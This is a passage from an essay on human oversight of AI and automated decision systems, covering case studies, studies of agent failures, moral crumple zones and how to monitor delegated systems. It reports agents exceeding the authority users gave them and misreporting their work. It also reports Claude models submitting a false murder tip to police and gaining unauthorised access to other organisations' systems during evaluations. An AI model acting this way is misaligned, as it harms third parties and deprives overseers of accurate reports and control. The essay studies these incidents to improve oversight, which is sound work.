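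The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a person's corrections are now more likely to make decisions worse. But an overseer who slightly worsens thousands of ordinary decisions might still be worth having if they prevent one disaster, and experiments of this kind include hardly any disasters.

### Where oversight has helped

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a score that predicts, from public records, how likely a child is to be placed in care. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the staff also reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports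 about Black and white children to 9%, when it would have been 20% if they had simply followed the algorithm.

These workers had information the software lacked, because they heard the caller's account and could look through the family's records themselves. They had also done this work before the county introduced the score, and they were allowed to disagree with it. Utah's reviewing doctors see only what the AI system gathered, so they lack this extra information.

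### Overseeing agents

AI agents are harder to oversee than software that gives a score, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports back. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they had not wanted. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories, such as an agent exceeding the authority the user had given it or misreporting what it had done. When they showed examples to 73 experienced users, the failures that participants considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice.

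The study measured opinions, and people may rate a failure as severe partly because it is hard to notice. It also found that participants thought a failure was easier to notice if they had experienced it themselves than if they had only imagined it. An organisation could therefore show its overseers real failures before they start, although the study did not test whether this improves detection.

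People assigned to check an agent can vary widely in how much checking they do. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. All of them were nominally "in the loop", but they worked in three different ways. Some went back and forth with the model throughout, some used it only for chosen parts of the task, and the "self-automators" handed over nearly the whole task and added little. A manager who saw only the finished reports could not easily have told which consultants had checked anything.

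How an AI system is presented can also affect how well people oversee it. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers by the consultancy BCG. When the researchers described an AI agent as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned less accountability for errors to individual people (down 9 percentage points) and more to the AI (up 8). BCG sells advice on adopting AI and has no obvious incentive to find this. A company can easily avoid the effect by not describing its AI agents as employees.

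### Whether explanations help

An overseer who knows why a system reached its conclusion should be better at spotting mistakes. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether effective human oversight reduces the need for AI systems to be explainable. Most of the panel thought it does not, because people who cannot see a system's reasons can only accept or reject its answers blindly. A minority thought good oversight could at least partly make up for missing explanations. Global HR Community's *AI Explainability* reproduces the magazine and BCG's article on the debate.

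The experiments give the minority some support. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. The problem is worse with language models, because the explanations they write may not describe how they reached their answers.

People can oversee some systems without an explanation of how they reach their results. A laboratory can check a blood analyser by running samples whose results it already knows. This works only for tasks with known answers. If a system decides whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse, a reviewer needs to know which facts it relied on to identify what it overlooked. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI* describes a paper on the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify. For judgments like the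 one about the claimant, an explanation closes that gap only if the reviewer can compare it with the evidence.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can serve a similar purpose for automated systems. When something goes wrong, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

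One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in control, put the aircraft into a stall they did not recognise. Much of the later discussion focused on their errors. Elish points out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the worst moment.

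The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear case. An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez did something wrong and could probably have prevented the death. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and investigators criticised the company for doing too little to counter the inattention that such monotonous work predictably causes.

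Office workers can end up in the same position without any crash. An employee who has to tell a customer why software refused a loan is defending a decision they did not make and may be unable to change. Naming someone as accountable does not help if that person lacks real authority. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests testing for this authority by looking for a single instance in which the accountable person overruled the system. If the records contain none, the person may not have that authority in practice.

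If reviewers never override a system, they may be missing its mistakes, or it may not be making any. An employer can test this by planting errors. If the reviewers approve them, the employer learns that its oversight doesn't work before anyone has to be blamed for a real failure.

It can also be difficult to identify the responsible person. A Tech Policy Press article reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. It also objects that oversight rules often do not specify the level at which somebody must watch, so the required observer may be watching the wrong thing. When an organisation cannot trace an agent's actions, the nearest employee is easy to blame because nobody can show who else made the decision.

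### A false tip to the police

If nobody approves an agent's actions, its operator has to find mistakes afterwards. This can take a long time, as it did at Anthropic. On 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

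Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police had not noticed the tip either, and later found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

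Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of form submission among four types of unintended action, and says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes the outcome here, but it was someone else's spam filter that stopped the tip, not Anthropic's review. If a detective had received the tip, 81 days would have been long enough to question an innocent person or upset a victim's family, and no later audit could have undone that.

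Anthropic had already searched its records for more serious cases, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It described these searches in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because the company had not realised that some transcripts outside that set also involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.

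At one minute each, the flagged transcripts would take one person about 100 years of full-time work to review. Software therefore has to do most of the reviewing, and a model that reviews similar models may share their blind spots. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four, which is reassuring about the kind of problem it looked for. An auditor still has to know what to look for and which records might contain it.

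### What a delegator still has to do

Delegators who review no individual cases still have to choose the system, and they need better evidence than a sales presentation. Developers often publish little of it. Tech Policy Press cites an index of 30 leading agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no outside testing. Delegators therefore have to test the system on their own cases, including rare and awkward ones, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updates it. The Philadelphia tip is a reason to run these tests on copies of websites, so that a mistaken submission reaches nobody.

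Monitoring continues after the system is in use. To keep human monitors alert, airport X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. Screeners then see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many they miss. A hospital could do the same with invented patients, provided that it removes them before staff act on them.

People affected by a decision notice things that monitoring misses, so the delegator has to hear appeals, as EU law requires platforms to do. Whoever hears an appeal needs the power to reverse the decision and evidence beyond the score that led to it. Appeals are a poor substitute for monitoring, though, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, such as a decision by software not to show them a job advertisement.

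When appeals or audits show the same mistake repeatedly, somebody has to revise the rule as well as correct the individual results. That person needs to understand what the duty is for, since software can apply a bad rule correctly, as Robodebt's did. They also need to be senior enough to admit that the rule was wrong after the institution has relied on it for months.

Finally, the delegator must be able to stop the system. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its investigation. A company can suspend its own tests with little effect on anyone else. But an emergency department that relies on software for triage can switch it off only if enough nurses still know how to do the work, so it has to keep paying for their practice while the software runs well.
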